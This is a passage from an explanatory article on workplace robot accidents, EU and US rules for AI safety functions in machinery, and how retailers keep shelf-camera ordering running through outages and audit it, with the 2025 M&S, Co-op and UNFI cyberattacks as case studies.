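Early reports blamed a recognition error. The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* reported that the police believed the sensor had recognised the man as a box. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* reported more cautiously that the machine had "apparently" failed to tell him from the boxes.

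The police soon came to think human error was a more likely cause than a fault in the machine, according to the Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*. An anonymous official said security video showed the man near the robot with a box in his hands, which probably triggered it. He said this was clearly not a case of a robot confusing a person with a box. The head of investigations added that the robot did not use advanced AI and simply moved boxes onto pallets.

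The police don't appear to have published a final finding, so Goseong is not an established case of a machine mistaking a person for an object. The later account is in some ways more worrying, because if the sensor detected a real box, it worked as intended and the robot still crushed the man holding it. A more accurate box detector would not have helped him. He needed a separate function that detected people, or a machine with its power locked off.

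### Why people are near the machine

Williams, the inspector in Goseong and the worker under the forks all seem to have approached a machine to check it or fix a problem. So did Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator in Alabama. According to the Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, she entered a robot enclosure in June 2016 to troubleshoot a sensor fault, and one of the machines started up.

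People fixing or cleaning a machine are often in places that its normal protection doesn't cover. The Asia Business Daily reports 355 casualties from industrial robots in South Korea between 2011 and 2020, including 29 deaths. In 53% of cases a machine caught or pinched someone, and in 34% it struck them. These figures don't separate maintenance from ordinary work, but the newspaper also describes a woman who died while cleaning robot equipment after a colleague accidentally started it.

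An edge model's accuracy affects safety even when the model isn't a safety function, because false stops send people to the machines. If a warehouse has 20 trucks and each stops twice a shift because its model wrongly detects an obstacle, someone has to walk up to a machine 40 times a shift. If a proper lockout takes five minutes, staff would spend more than three hours a shift on lockouts alone, and some of them will start to skip it. Reducing false stops reduces both the number of visits and the temptation to skip the lockout.

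### Can a learned model be the safety function?

TR 5469 distinguishes three uses of AI:

- **AI inside the safety function.** For example, a model detects people in camera images, and the machine stops when it finds one.
- **Ordinary safety functions around an AI-controlled machine.** A scanner stops a truck whose route a model has planned.
- **AI as a design tool.** A model helps engineers to develop a safety function but doesn't run in the finished machine.

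Using AI in the safety function itself is controversial. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), by Michael Bearman, rules it out. TR 5469 doesn't go that far, but it explains why a learned model is difficult to use as a safety component. Engineers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does. If its training data omit an important case, the model will be wrong about that case, and adding more examples of common cases can make it worse at rare ones. A model that keeps learning after installation also moves away from the behaviour engineers tested.

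The best argument against relying on simple sensors is that they have failed to protect people too. A scanner near the floor can't detect a man kneeling under raised forks if he is outside its field, but a camera might. A scanner also can't tell a strip of plastic from a leg, and in the 2015 accident the resulting false alarms gave workers a reason to approach the vehicles.

The trade press has become more open to AI in this role. *Autonomy Demands Safety* (Stackpole, 2026) describes AI as helping to drive new safety systems that handle closer contact between people and machines. *Why AI Could Become Standard in Logistics Safety by 2030* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) describes safety teams rethinking how they identify risks from moving workers, vehicles and machines. Identifying risks is easier than stopping a truck, however, because a model that counts near misses for a safety manager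 can overlook one without anyone getting hurt.

The disagreement is about whether a manufacturer can show that a model misses people rarely enough in all the conditions the machine will work in. An independent certificate would help only if it named those conditions, such as lighting, clothing, postures and distances, and applied to one fixed version of the model. A certificate for the camera's electronics would not be enough. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of injury rates between sites that rely on AI to detect people and sites that use only conventional sensors.

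In the meantime, a site can use both. Suppose a scanner misses 10% of people in awkward positions, a model misses 5% of them, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | People missed |
|---|---|
| The machine stops if either one detects a person | 0.5% |
| The machine stops only if both detect a person | 14.5% |

Stopping when either the scanner or the model detects a person is much safer than using the scanner alone, but it causes more false stops. The true miss rate would be higher than 0.5%, because someone crouching behind a pallet is hidden from both. Requiring both to detect a person is less safe than using the scanner alone, although it would prevent many of the stops caused by plastic. The model should therefore be able to trigger extra stops without being able to cancel any.

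TR 5469 includes a similar idea, a supervision function that keeps an AI system's behaviour within safe limits. The report offers guidance rather than requirements, so a manufacturer can't certify a product against it. ISO/IEC is preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, under the same title, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Its third part, which gives examples of how to apply the specification, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed in April 2026.

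Bearman's rule is the sensible default for a warehouse or shop for now, since few buyers could judge a manufacturer's evidence for themselves. But "never" is too strict as a permanent rule. If a model's makers can demonstrate its miss rate under known conditions, refusing to use the model could leave some people less protected.

### European machinery law

European law doesn't ban AI in safety functions, but the rules are changing quickly:

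| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 took effect and moved machinery out of the direct reach of most of the AI Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for adding the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the machinery rules |

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which can include AI that performs a safety function in a machine. Without the July change, a manufacturer of such a machine would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Machinery Regulation is now the main technical framework for these machines, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks. Examples in the analysis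 include anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect people.

The change may leave a gap of about 18 months, from January 2027 to August 2028, in which the Machinery Regulation applies but its detailed AI requirements don't yet exist. Manufacturers must still meet the Regulation's essential health and safety requirements during the gap. EUROGIP adds that they may use standards written for the AI Act until there are AI standards for machinery. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), two lawyers who wrote before the final vote, warn manufacturers not to wait for those standards and advise them to carry out risk assessments based on current technical standards and the state of science.

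The Machinery Regulation treats anyone who substantially modifies a machine as its manufacturer, and the modification can be digital. A warehouse operator that buys a driverless truck and replaces the software that detects people could therefore take on the manufacturer's legal duties.

### The dispute over "self-evolving" models

The Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", but it doesn't define that phrase. Almost every model in a warehouse learns during training and then stays fixed, so the rule could cover nearly all of the machine-learning safety components there or very few, depending on whether learning during training counts as self-evolving.

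Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues for the broad reading. In its view, the risk comes from behaviour that a system has learned rather than behaviour a programmer wrote, and a frozen model has also learned its behaviour. A neural network trained to detect hazards would therefore need an independent assessment even if it never changes after training. Intertek sells help with this kind of compliance, so the broad reading would bring it business.

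The narrow reading relies on the ordinary meaning of the words. A frozen model gives the same answer to the same image every day, so it is odd to describe it as evolving, let alone by itself. Supporters can also argue that continuous learning creates a separate problem, because the model in use may differ from the one that was tested. But a rule that covered only models that learn after installation would exclude most of the AI that manufacturers want to use for safety.

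No court can have settled the question, because the Regulation doesn't apply until January. The answer may matter less for devices that detect people, which the Regulation puts on a second list. Their manufacturers can assess their own products only if harmonised standards, meaning those the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP notes that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the Machinery Regulation, so a company that wants to sell an AI-based person detector in 2027 should probably plan for an independent assessment under either reading.

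### American workplace rules

The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation, and OSHA has no standard specifically for robots. OSHA relies on broader rules about lockout, machine guards and powered trucks. Where none of these applies, it can use the General Duty Clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

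MHL News' *Fate's Often our Cruelest Teacher*, written after an accident with an automated guided vehicle, lists what an OSHA inspector has to document under that clause:

- A hazard exists.
- Employees are exposed to it.
- The employer knew about it, or would have known with reasonable diligence.
- A feasible way to reduce it exists.

Standards such as ISO 10218 are voluntary in the United States, but an inspector can use them as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it. A company's own records can also count against it. If a truck's log shows 30 near misses at one corner and nobody moved the route, the company will have trouble arguing that it didn't know about the hazard.

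These duties fall on the employer, even if it buys a certified machine. Breaching them can lead to criminal charges. The company that employed Regina Elsea pleaded guilty to a charge related to her death, and a court ordered it to pay $1.5 million in fines and restitution, serve probation and carry out a safety plan. But such enforcement usually follows an injury, while the European rules require an assessment before the machine goes on sale.

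### What binds a model that only orders stock

Very little safety law applies to a model that only orders stock. European Union Regulation 2026/1744, commonly called the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, excludes AI from the definition of a safety component if it is used only for non-safety purposes such as efficiency, automation or quality control. The exclusion doesn't apply if a failure would endanger health and safety, but a false zero that wastes 24 tubs of soup clearly wouldn't.

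Companies that provide or use AI systems in the EU must still take measures to help their staff understand AI, though the law doesn't require any particular level of knowledge. Data protection law also applies if the pictures show identifiable shoppers or employees.

A shelf system could also become high-risk under the AI Act if it is used to monitor and evaluate employees' performance, which is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A European retailer that judged its staff by Focal's restock-counting feature might therefore have a high-risk system, even though the part that orders stock is not high-risk. The Omnibus has postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

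In the United States, OSHA has no specific rule for ordering software, but the employer's general duties cover the software's physical effects. If a faulty update sends 40 unneeded pallets to a store and staff stack them in front of a fire exit, the store is responsible for the blocked exit, whatever caused the order.

A company's legal position can change when it uses the same sensor reading for a new purpose. Employees may at first use a camera's reports of empty pallet positions only to see where there is room. If those reports later determine where a driverless truck puts down its load, a wrong reading could cause the truck to pin someone, as in the 2019 accident. The company therefore needs a new risk assessment before it connects the camera to the truck, even though the model hasn't changed.

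## Running the site when the model or network fails

A driverless truck that loses its sensors can stop where it is, but an ordering system has no similarly safe way to stop. If the software stops ordering, the shelves empty over the next few days. If it repeats its last order, it buys the wrong amount. For example, if a shop sells 60 loaves on a Saturday and 35 on each weekday, repeating Saturday's order of 60 from Monday to Friday would leave it with 125 unsold loaves.

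A retailer has to choose a fallback in advance, and the right one depends partly on what has failed. If only the cameras are down, sales still lower the stock record and deliveries still raise it, so the store can order the way it did before it had cameras. If the sales data stop arriving too, the record stays at its last value while customers keep buying, so the software orders too little.

### What to order in the meantime

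The mildest fallback is to freeze camera-based changes to the stock record and let the ordinary reorder rule run. Any phantom inventory stays in the record, but the outage adds no false zeros. The software can instead order what the sales forecast predicts, ignoring the cameras and, if necessary, the stock record. Staff can also check the shelf and backroom and write the orders themselves, which works well for a few hundred products but not for 20,000.

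The time a store can wait before ordering a product is roughly:

time left = available stock ÷ daily sales − delivery time

With 20 tubs of soup, sales of four a day and next-day delivery, the store has four days. If it has 20 days' supply of a tinned product and the supplier takes 18 days, it has only two. The tins are more urgent, although a mistake with the soup is more wasteful. Shelf life and delivery time together suggest a fallback for each product:

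| | Delivery in a day or two | Delivery in a week or more |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps for months | Freeze camera changes and let the reorder rule run | Order from the forecast, since any surplus will sell later |
| Keeps for days | Staff count and order by hand | Order from the forecast and accept some waste or some gaps |

Counting doesn't help much with the last group, which might include imported flowers, because whatever is in the store today will have sold or wilted before the new delivery arrives.

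Ordering from the forecast alone gets riskier with time. Suppose daily soup sales typically differ from the forecast by two tubs, and the differences are independent. After four days the stock is typically off by four tubs (2 × √4), and after 25 days by 10. A forecast that is 10% too high adds another 10 tubs of error over those 25 days. Ordering this way is reasonable for a few days with fresh food and for a few weeks with tins.

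### Detecting a fault and containing it

A heartbeat is a short message that a device sends at regular intervals to show that it is working. One missed heartbeat usually means a moment of bad Wi-Fi. If 400 cameras each send a heartbeat every ten minutes, the store should receive 57,600 a day. If 1% are lost at random, alerting on every miss would produce 576 false alerts a day. Alerting only after three misses in a row cuts that to about one every 17 days, and staff still learn of a real failure within about half an hour. In practice, lost messages tend to cluster, so there would be more false alerts than this.

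Heartbeats also use power. A heartbeat every ten minutes would use as much energy as an hourly picture, and halve the battery life, if each one took two seconds at the current Yücel and colleagues measured for taking and sending a picture. A battery-powered camera can use its hourly picture as the heartbeat, as long as it sends something even when the shelf hasn't changed.

A heartbeat shows that a camera has power and a connection, but not that it has a useful view. A camera knocked towards the ceiling still sends heartbeats. The software can catch this by checking every picture for a fixed feature, such as the corner of the shelf. The store's computer must also send heartbeats to a system outside the store, because it can't report a failure once it has failed.

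Every reading also needs an expiry time, counted from when the camera took the picture rather than when it arrived. With hourly scans, a two-hour limit allows for one missed picture. The limit can vary with the action. A four-hour-old picture of a gap may still justify sending someone to look, but not ordering fresh soup.

Once a reading expires, the software should change the shelf's status to "unknown". It should never treat missing data as "empty" or "full", which is an easy mistake because many programs turn a blank into a zero. Suppose a site has 400 cameras that each cover 50 shelf positions, and a faulty Wi-Fi access point cuts off 40 of them. A program that read the blanks as empty shelves would report 2,000 gaps. If 5% of those positions were really empty, about 1,900 of the reports would be false.

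When the software treats missing data as "full", the damage is harder to see. It closes restocking tasks that nobody has done, and the forecast counts low sales from an empty shelf as weak demand. The sales history should therefore also mark the hours without data as "unknown".

When the connection to a supplier returns after an outage, the software should discard any unsent orders and calculate a new one, counting anything staff have ordered by phone as incoming stock. Suppose the connection drops on the evening the shampoo record falls to 8 bottles, and the software doesn't count unsent orders as incoming stock. It writes an order for 16 bottles that evening, 20 the next and 24 the one after. If it sends all three when the connection returns, the shop receives 60 bottles, or 15 days' sales.

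If the connection drops while the software is sending an order, it can't determine whether the supplier received the order, so it may send it again. Sending it twice does no harm if every order has a unique number and the supplier's system ignores numbers it has already accepted.

Finally, staff need a switch that suspends automatic action. It should work without the network and have separate settings for orders, stock corrections and tasks. Readings should continue while automatic action is suspended, and a restart shouldn't turn it back on. The software should record who used the switch and why, since analysts at Target Canada turned off automatic replenishment to improve their own figures.

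Stores need a switch to suspend automatic ordering even when every camera works. The Irish Times' *Supervalu removes frozen and chilled food from shelves at 13 stores* (2026) reports that the Irish stores cleared the food after a cyberattack on their fridges. A shelf camera in one of these stores would have correctly detected empty shelves. Unless someone had suspended ordering, the software might have ordered more chilled food for fridges that nobody could trust.

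### A camera offline for six hours

Suppose a mains-powered camera scans 50 shelf positions every hour, including the fresh soup, and loses its connection just after 9:10 a.m. The supplier's deadline is 2 p.m. With the safeguards above, the day might go like this:

| Time | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The last picture shows soup on the shelf | The software records "stocked", valid until 11:00 |
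| 9:40 | The third heartbeat in a row is missing | The software alerts staff |
| 11:00 | The reading expires | All 50 positions become "unknown", and camera-based stock corrections stop there |
| 13:00 | An employee counts the fresh food | The employee finds six tubs of soup and corrects the record, which showed 10 |
| 14:00 | The supplier's deadline | The software orders 18 tubs, using the corrected record |
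| 15:10 | The camera reconnects | Nothing happens until it takes a new picture |
| 16:00 | First new picture | The software sends restocking tasks |
| 17:00 | Second new picture | The software may propose stock corrections again |

The camera misses six scans, from 10:00 to 15:00. A gap that opens on the shelf between the 9:00 and 16:00 pictures goes undetected for three and a half hours on average, compared with the usual 30 minutes. That is a small loss, and an employee who walks past the shelf can reduce it. Without the count at 13:00, the software wouldn't have ordered any soup, because its recorded stock of 10 was above the reorder point of 8.

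If the software read missing data as "empty", it would report 50 gaps at 10:00, about 47 of them false. Requiring a second matching scan wouldn't stop the resulting orders, because the missing data at 11:00 would match the missing data at 10:00. Any pictures the camera stored while offline should keep their original times and go into the history without triggering anything.

### Three companies that lost automated ordering in 2025

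Marks & Spencer and Co-op in Britain and the wholesaler UNFI in the United States all lost automated ordering after cyberattacks in the spring of 2025. The companies shut down many of the systems themselves to contain the attackers. No faulty model was to blame, but the cases still show the risk of depending on automation, because a store that can't order automatically faces the same problem whatever the cause.

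Attackers entered Marks & Spencer's systems on 17 April, and the company noticed two days later, according to a parliamentary hearing transcript published on Beyond the Vote. By the end of the month, some stores were short of food (Reuters, *Britain's M&S says cyber attack has hit food availability in some stores*, 2025). *Hack fallout Every day costs chain millions in lost sales* (Butler and Milmo, 2025) describes staff checking fridge temperatures by hand.

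The company switched to manual forecasting, ordering and replenishment. Its managers couldn't see clearly what stock they had, so they sent food out to fill the shelves, according to a results call transcribed by Stock Alarm. Food sales still rose 7.8% in the half-year to 27 September. But Marks and Spencer's *Interim Results for the 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025) shows the operating margin on food falling from 5.1% to 2.0%, largely because manual allocation led to more markdowns, waste and stock loss.

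The attack reduced food profit by £127 million, the finance director said in a presentation transcribed in MarketBeat's *Marks and Spencer Group H1 25/26 Earnings Report* (2025). That was about £30 million more than the company expected, because stores needed manual replenishment for longer than planned. Clothing and homeware lost about £200 million more, but much of that came from closing the website for six weeks.

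Marks and Spencer had restored its food systems by November. Its *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) reports a food margin of 4.6% for the full year, but the company spent much of the second half clearing surplus seasonal clothing. The report also lists £131.3 million of incident-related costs and £100 million of insurance payments.

The cyber-attack on Co-op began on 25 April, and the company shut down more systems on 2 May. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Co-op's digital chief said that stores relied on continuity plans for food ordering for about two weeks. Asian Trader's *Co-op restocking shelves after cyber-attack* reports that the company stopped ordering all but essential goods. Shop workers told The Record on 12 May that deliveries from the large depots were well below 20% of normal (*Fears 'hackers still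 in the system' leave Co-op shelves running empty*, 2025).

Co-op prioritised meat, eggs and milk, which have strict disposal rules once past their dates, while fruit, vegetables and tins ran short. It also put remote "lifeline" stores first, including those on the Scottish island of Islay, where it runs the only large grocery. Its wholesale business was unaffected, so it used that network to send about 350,000 cases to 209 shops run by independent co-operatives, according to Co-op's *Half-year Report* (2025).

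Co-op's *Cyber Incident* (2025) reported that the ordering system was fully back by 14 May and promised better-stocked shelves from the following weekend. Co-op (2026) puts the incident's cost for the year at £285 million in revenue and £107 million in profit across the whole group, including its legal and funeral services.

UNFI detected a cyberattack on 5 June and shut down its entire network the next day. Food Trade News' *Cyberattack Hit Could Cost As Much As $425 Million At UNFI* (2025) describes widespread shortages among its customers, which included more than 500 Whole Foods shops. The wholesaler used manual workarounds, and The Record cites local reports of grocers tracking deliveries with pen and paper. UNFI restored online ordering on 16 June. On 26 June, it announced that its core systems were back (UNFI, 2025). Several retailers told Food Trade News that service didn't return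 to its earlier level until July.

SecurityWeek's *United Natural Foods Projects Up to $400M Sales Hit From June Cyberattack* reports company estimates of $350–400 million in lost sales and $50–60 million in lost net income, with insurance expected to cover most of it. The $425 million in the Food Trade News headline is lost sales plus extra costs, so it greatly overstates the lost profit.

Of the two British retailers, Marks & Spencer kept sending out food, which increased waste, while Co-op cut its orders and ran out of many products. Co-op still reported waste from the way it allocated stock. The published figures can't show which choice cost less, because Marks & Spencer went without its normal systems for much longer.

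### Restarting automatic ordering

When the connection returns, the stock record may be badly wrong. Some sales may be missing, deliveries may exist only on paper, and staff may not have scanned out the waste. If the software starts ordering from that record, it can turn a two-week outage into months of errors. A safer restart takes one product category at a time:

1. Restore the sales data and delivery scans, so that the record stays correct after the count.
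2. Enter every order that staff placed by phone or on paper as units on order.
3. Count the category, including the backroom, and note the time of the count.
4. Have the software propose orders for a day or two while a manager compares them with the shelves.
5. Allow automatic orders again, and turn camera-based stock corrections back on last.

The time of the count matters because paperwork arrives late. Suppose staff count 20 tubs of soup on Tuesday, and on Wednesday someone enters a delivery note for 24 tubs that came on Monday. The record rises to 44, and 24 of those tubs are phantom inventory. The software should keep the late entry for the accounts but leave the stock record unchanged if staff have counted the item since the delivery.

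Staff should count fresh food first, because a wrong order quickly becomes waste. If a store has 1,500 fresh products and each takes a minute to count, three people can finish in a little over eight hours. Counting all 20,000 products would take 333 hours of work. Products with long delivery times should come next, followed by fast sellers. Slow sellers can wait longest, but staff shouldn't skip them, because their automatic reordering is the most likely to freeze.

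Head office should spread out the first orders after an outage. If every store is short six days' stock and orders all of it with a normal day's supply, suppliers receive seven times their usual daily orders. Spreading the shortfall over six days reduces that to twice the usual amount. Forecasters should mark the outage days as unreliable in the sales history.

Running a site through an outage depends on people who can still order by hand. Marks & Spencer's chairman told MPs that shop staff had to work in ways they hadn't used for 30 years, and its general counsel advised other companies to make sure they could run on pen and paper. Co-op had paper systems ready, but its general counsel said the key question was how often a company tests them.

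Store managers need training as well as senior managers. An anonymous Marks & Spencer employee quoted in Retail Tech Innovation Hub's *Marks and Spencer lacked business continuity plan amid ongoing cyber attack chaos* said the company had no plan for a cyber attack, while the chair of the parliamentary hearing said it had run scenario-planning workshops. Both could be true, because a workshop at head office doesn't teach store managers how much of each product to order.

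A store could hold a short monthly drill in which the manager writes the order for one category before seeing the software's version, then compares both with what sells over the next few days. The drill costs little and wastes no food, because the store can still send the software's order. Once or twice a year, the manager should place a real order by phone to check that the supplier can take it.

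Each store also needs a printed list, updated weekly, of the 200 or so products to order first. It should give normal daily sales, case sizes, delivery times, and suppliers' phone numbers and deadlines. Ordering 200 products at two minutes each takes almost seven hours, so several people need to share the work to get the orders out by 2 p.m.

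## Testing before launch and auditing afterwards

A retailer can test a new camera system in much the same way as a manager practises ordering in the monthly drill, by letting the software make decisions for several weeks before any of them take effect. It can then extend the software's authority in stages:

| Stage | What the software may do | What the retailer needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Test on unfamiliar stores | Nothing | Precision and recall hold up in every store |
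| Shadow mode | Record what it would have done | Few of its orders and stock corrections would have been wrong |
| A few stores | Send people to shelves | Workers find real gaps and can fill them |
| Controlled comparison | Propose or place orders in some stores | Those stores earn more than similar stores, after waste and labour |
| Wider release | The same in more stores | The results hold in each new group |

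The retailer should set the pass mark for each stage before that stage starts, because a team that has worked on a project for a year can find reasons to accept almost any result.

The first test should include photographs from stores that supplied no training images, not just photographs held back at random. The results should show recall for the worst store as well as the average. If recall is 97% in nine stores and 70% in the tenth, the average is still 94%, but the tenth store can't rely on the system.

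In shadow mode, the model runs on live data, but the software only records the actions it would have taken. If it drafts an order for 24 tubs of soup, an employee checks the shelf and the backroom before a restock changes the stock levels. The test should last long enough to include a promotion, a new planogram and some new packaging.

Shadow mode tends to hide errors that build up over time. In the soup example, a false zero led to a second unnecessary order four days later. In shadow mode, the false zero never enters the record, so the second order never appears. To catch such errors, the software can keep a separate copy of the stock record that includes its own corrections and the deliveries it would have ordered.

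Next, a few stores can let the software send staff to shelves, since a mistake at this stage costs about £1. This tests whether correct alarms lead to full shelves. In an interview published by IGD, a British grocery research organisation, a vendor said a European grocer had found that staff could resolve about 30% of detected gaps within 12 hours. Better detection alone would not have filled the other 70% in that time.

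### Comparing stores

A system can pass the first three stages and still lose money. Suppose stores with cameras differ from similar stores without them in these ways each week:

| Change per store | Effect on profit |
|---|---|
| £2,000 more sales, at a 30% profit margin | +£600 |
| More wasted fresh food | −£250 |
| 20 more hours of work, at £12 an hour | −£240 |
| Total | +£110 |

Only £110 of the £2,000 rise in sales is left to pay for the cameras and software. The retailer should also count wrong orders separately, for example orders for products that already had enough stock to last until the following delivery. Some of the surplus will still be in the backroom when the trial ends, so it won't yet appear as waste.

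Signed error, which Western Grocer lists as a measure of stock accuracy, can hide mistakes because records that are too high cancel out those that are too low. If a camera system leaves one record 10 units too high and makes another 10 units too low, the signed error is zero although both records are wrong. Counting the share of wrong records, or adding up the errors regardless of direction, avoids this problem.

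The number of stores limits what a comparison can show. Suppose the year-on-year change in sales typically varies by four percentage points from one store to another. Then the difference between two randomly chosen groups has roughly this margin of error:

| Stores in each group | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 4 | ±6.9 |
| 35 | ±1.9 |
| 500 | ±0.5 |

On this assumption, neither result in Simbe's eight-store trial, a 6.2% gain in discount stores and 0.9% in supermarkets, is clearly different from zero. Matching the stores more closely would reduce the margins of error. A disruption to fresh-food deliveries also affected the retailer around that time. If it affected the comparison stores more, the difference would look like a benefit of the robots.

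Tracking thousands of products doesn't make up for having few stores, because an event near one store can affect most of its sales at once. The experiment that found an 11% sales rise after a full count has this weakness, since it used only two stores. It is still worth copying how Rekik and colleagues checked that sales in the two stores had followed similar trends before the count, and how they measured each month separately. The gain was 65% larger in the second month than in the first, so a four-week trial would have understated the gain.

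A small chain can randomise product categories instead of stores, letting the software act on half the categories in each store. The chain should keep close substitutes in the same half, so that customers switching between them don't distort the result. Staff may also neglect categories that don't generate tasks, which would make the software look better than it is.

### How many alarms to check

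After launch, people have to keep checking a sample of the software's readings. The number of alarms they need to check depends on the expected precision, *p*, and the acceptable margin of error, *d*:

checks = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

The 1.96 in the formula gives 95% confidence. For a precision near 95% and a margin of two percentage points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.0004, or about 456 checks. A margin of one point would take four times as many. A less precise system also needs more checks, about 1,940 for a precision near 72% and a two-point margin.

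If auditors check 300 randomly chosen cases and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The same rule gives the three million hours for testing a safety function. If the auditors find one error in the 300 cases, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6%.

These numbers apply to each kind of action separately. If most of the 456 alarms led to shelf-filling tasks, the sample provides little evidence about orders for fresh food.

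### Checking the quiet shelves

Auditors cannot find missed gaps by checking alarms, because a missed gap produces no alarm. A model that reported only the ten most obvious gaps in a store with 1,000 would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 1%. Auditors therefore also have to check a random sample of the shelves where the system has reported no problem.

The scan in the earlier example did not flag 18,627 positions, seven of which were actually empty. If auditors check 300 of the unflagged positions and find no gaps, the rate of missed gaps is probably below 1%, but that could still mean up to 186 missed gaps. Since the scan found 993, its recall could be as low as 84%. To show that recall is at least 99%, auditors would have to check about 5,600 unflagged positions and find no gaps.

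It is easier to walk the whole store straight after a scan and note every gap, which retailers call a zero-balance walk. DeHoratius, Holzapfel and colleagues (2023) report in *Evaluating Count Prioritization Procedures for Improving Inventory Accuracy in Retail Stores* that the walk takes about two hours in an average store of the German drugstore chain dm, which has roughly 10,000 products in its core range. At that rate, a store with 20,000 positions might need four hours. The walk would measure precision as well as recall. The employee has to compare products with their price tags to catch gaps hidden by facing over.

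A large chain can then monitor recall with a few random checks in each store. If 500 stores each check 20 quiet positions a day, those 10,000 checks should find about four missed gaps at 99.3% recall, and about 27 if recall fell to 95%.

### Why a hundred checks in one store count for less

Checks in the same store are not independent. If glare from one window causes a false alarm, it probably causes others nearby, so the hundredth check in that store adds less information than the first check in another store.

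Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the number of checks by:

1 + (checks per store − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the share of the variation in errors that comes from differences between stores. For stock records, *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* puts that share at 2.7%, and Rekik and colleagues found 10% in British groceries. The 456 checks then become:

| Checks per store | If ρ is 2.7% | If ρ is 10% |
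|---|---|---|
| 10 | 567 checks in 57 stores | 866 checks in 87 stores |
| 50 | 1,059 checks in 22 stores | 2,690 checks in 54 stores |
| 100 | 1,675 checks in 17 stores | 4,970 checks in 50 stores |

Ten checks in each of many stores are far more efficient than 100 checks in each of a few. Camera errors may cluster more strongly within stores than stock-record errors do, because all the cameras in a store share its lighting. A retailer should therefore use its own first audit to estimate ρ, the correlation between errors in the same store.

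### Which products to count when labour is scarce

Random checks measure how often the records are wrong, but they are a slow way to find and correct errors. To do that faster, staff need a daily list of the products whose records are most likely to be wrong. DeHoratius and colleagues compared nine ways of making such a list at dm.

Teams of students counted about 500 products in each of ten stores on 16 days in the spring of 2017, including stock in backrooms and secondary displays. They didn't correct the records. In the count the researchers analysed, 31% of the records were wrong, ranging from 19% to 45% by store. The researchers made each list from data that existed before the count, then checked how many of the errors it would have caught.

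Seven of the methods were rules that sorted products by a single number, such as sales since the last count, recorded stock or time without a sale. The other two were models that estimated the probability of every possible stock level. The more complex one, the Bayesian model, also treated a lack of sales as evidence that the product had run out.

A list covering 4% of the products, about 400 in a typical dm store, gave these results:

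| Method | Share of all wrong records found | Share of hidden stockouts found |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4% | 4% |
| Most sales since the last count | 8.7% | Far fewer than the best methods |
| Lowest recorded stock | Fewer than random choice | 42% |
| Bayesian model | About the same as the sales rule | 39% |

A hidden stockout is a product that has run out while its record still shows stock. The 8.7% is low partly because the list was short and nearly a third of all records were wrong. About two-thirds of the products on the sales list had an error, compared with 31% on a random list.

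For every goal tested, at least one simple rule did about as well as the best method. The Bayesian model's advantage was that it did well on all the goals, but a list combining the sales rule with the low-stock rule was better at finding both kinds of problem at once. A retailer with few analysts can reasonably start with those two rules.

The 42% is less certain than it looks because there were fewer than 100 hidden stockouts in total, and they made up no more than 2% of any store's records. Rules based on time without a sale did worse than one might expect, possibly because dm already counted such products every day. They might do better at a retailer that doesn't.

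Newer models may have a larger advantage. Cardiff University reports that a machine-learning model its researchers helped develop finds about 19% more errors than leading conventional methods. The researchers used more than 1.3 million stock-audit observations from six grocers, and about nine in ten of the errors the model flagged were real. The announcement doesn't name the conventional methods, so the 19% advantage may not hold against a well-chosen rule like those at dm.

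Cameras change which products are worth counting. A shelf camera in effect does a zero-balance walk every hour, and DeHoratius and colleagues point out that such walks find only records that are too high. Earlier research found that the walks can also push records too low, which is the false-zero problem again. A store with cameras should therefore use most of its counting time on products with many sales since the last count, and some on products whose records the software has recently lowered.

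### Watching for drift

Audits happen too rarely to catch every sudden fault, such as one caused by a knocked camera or a new yoghurt lid. Between audits, head office can watch for these faults using data the system already produces, starting with the number of alarms from each device.

A weekly count of each camera's alarms should include only new ones, because an unfilled gap triggers another alarm every hour. Suppose a camera normally raises 25 new alarms a week. If they occur at random, the weekly number typically varies by about five (the square root of 25), so fewer than 10 or more than 40 would be unusual. A store with 400 cameras that used these limits would still investigate about one camera a week even if nothing were wrong. Real gaps come in clusters, for example after a late delivery, so the limits should be based on each camera's own history.

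A sudden drop deserves as much attention as a rise. A camera behind a new cardboard display may raise no alarms at all, which looks like a perfectly stocked shelf. The pattern across devices helps to find the cause:

| Where the alarm rate changes | Likely cause | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| One camera | A knock, dirt or a blocked view | Its latest picture |
| Most cameras in one store | A late delivery, new lighting or too few staff | Call the store |
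| One product in many stores | New packaging or a supplier shortage | Recent sales of the product |
| Every device running one version | A faulty update | The previous version |

Slow drift is easier to miss. If precision falls by one percentage point a week, no single week looks alarming, but after 20 weeks precision has fallen from 95% to 75%. Auditors should therefore compare each week's figures with those from launch as well as those from the week before.

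Checking the camera's reports against sales data can stop a single bad order, and it can also reveal drift if head office tracks how often the two disagree. If sales from shelves that the camera reports as empty increase, false alarms have probably increased too. If a fast-selling product stops selling while the camera reports a full shelf, that is one of the few automatic signs that the camera has missed an empty shelf.

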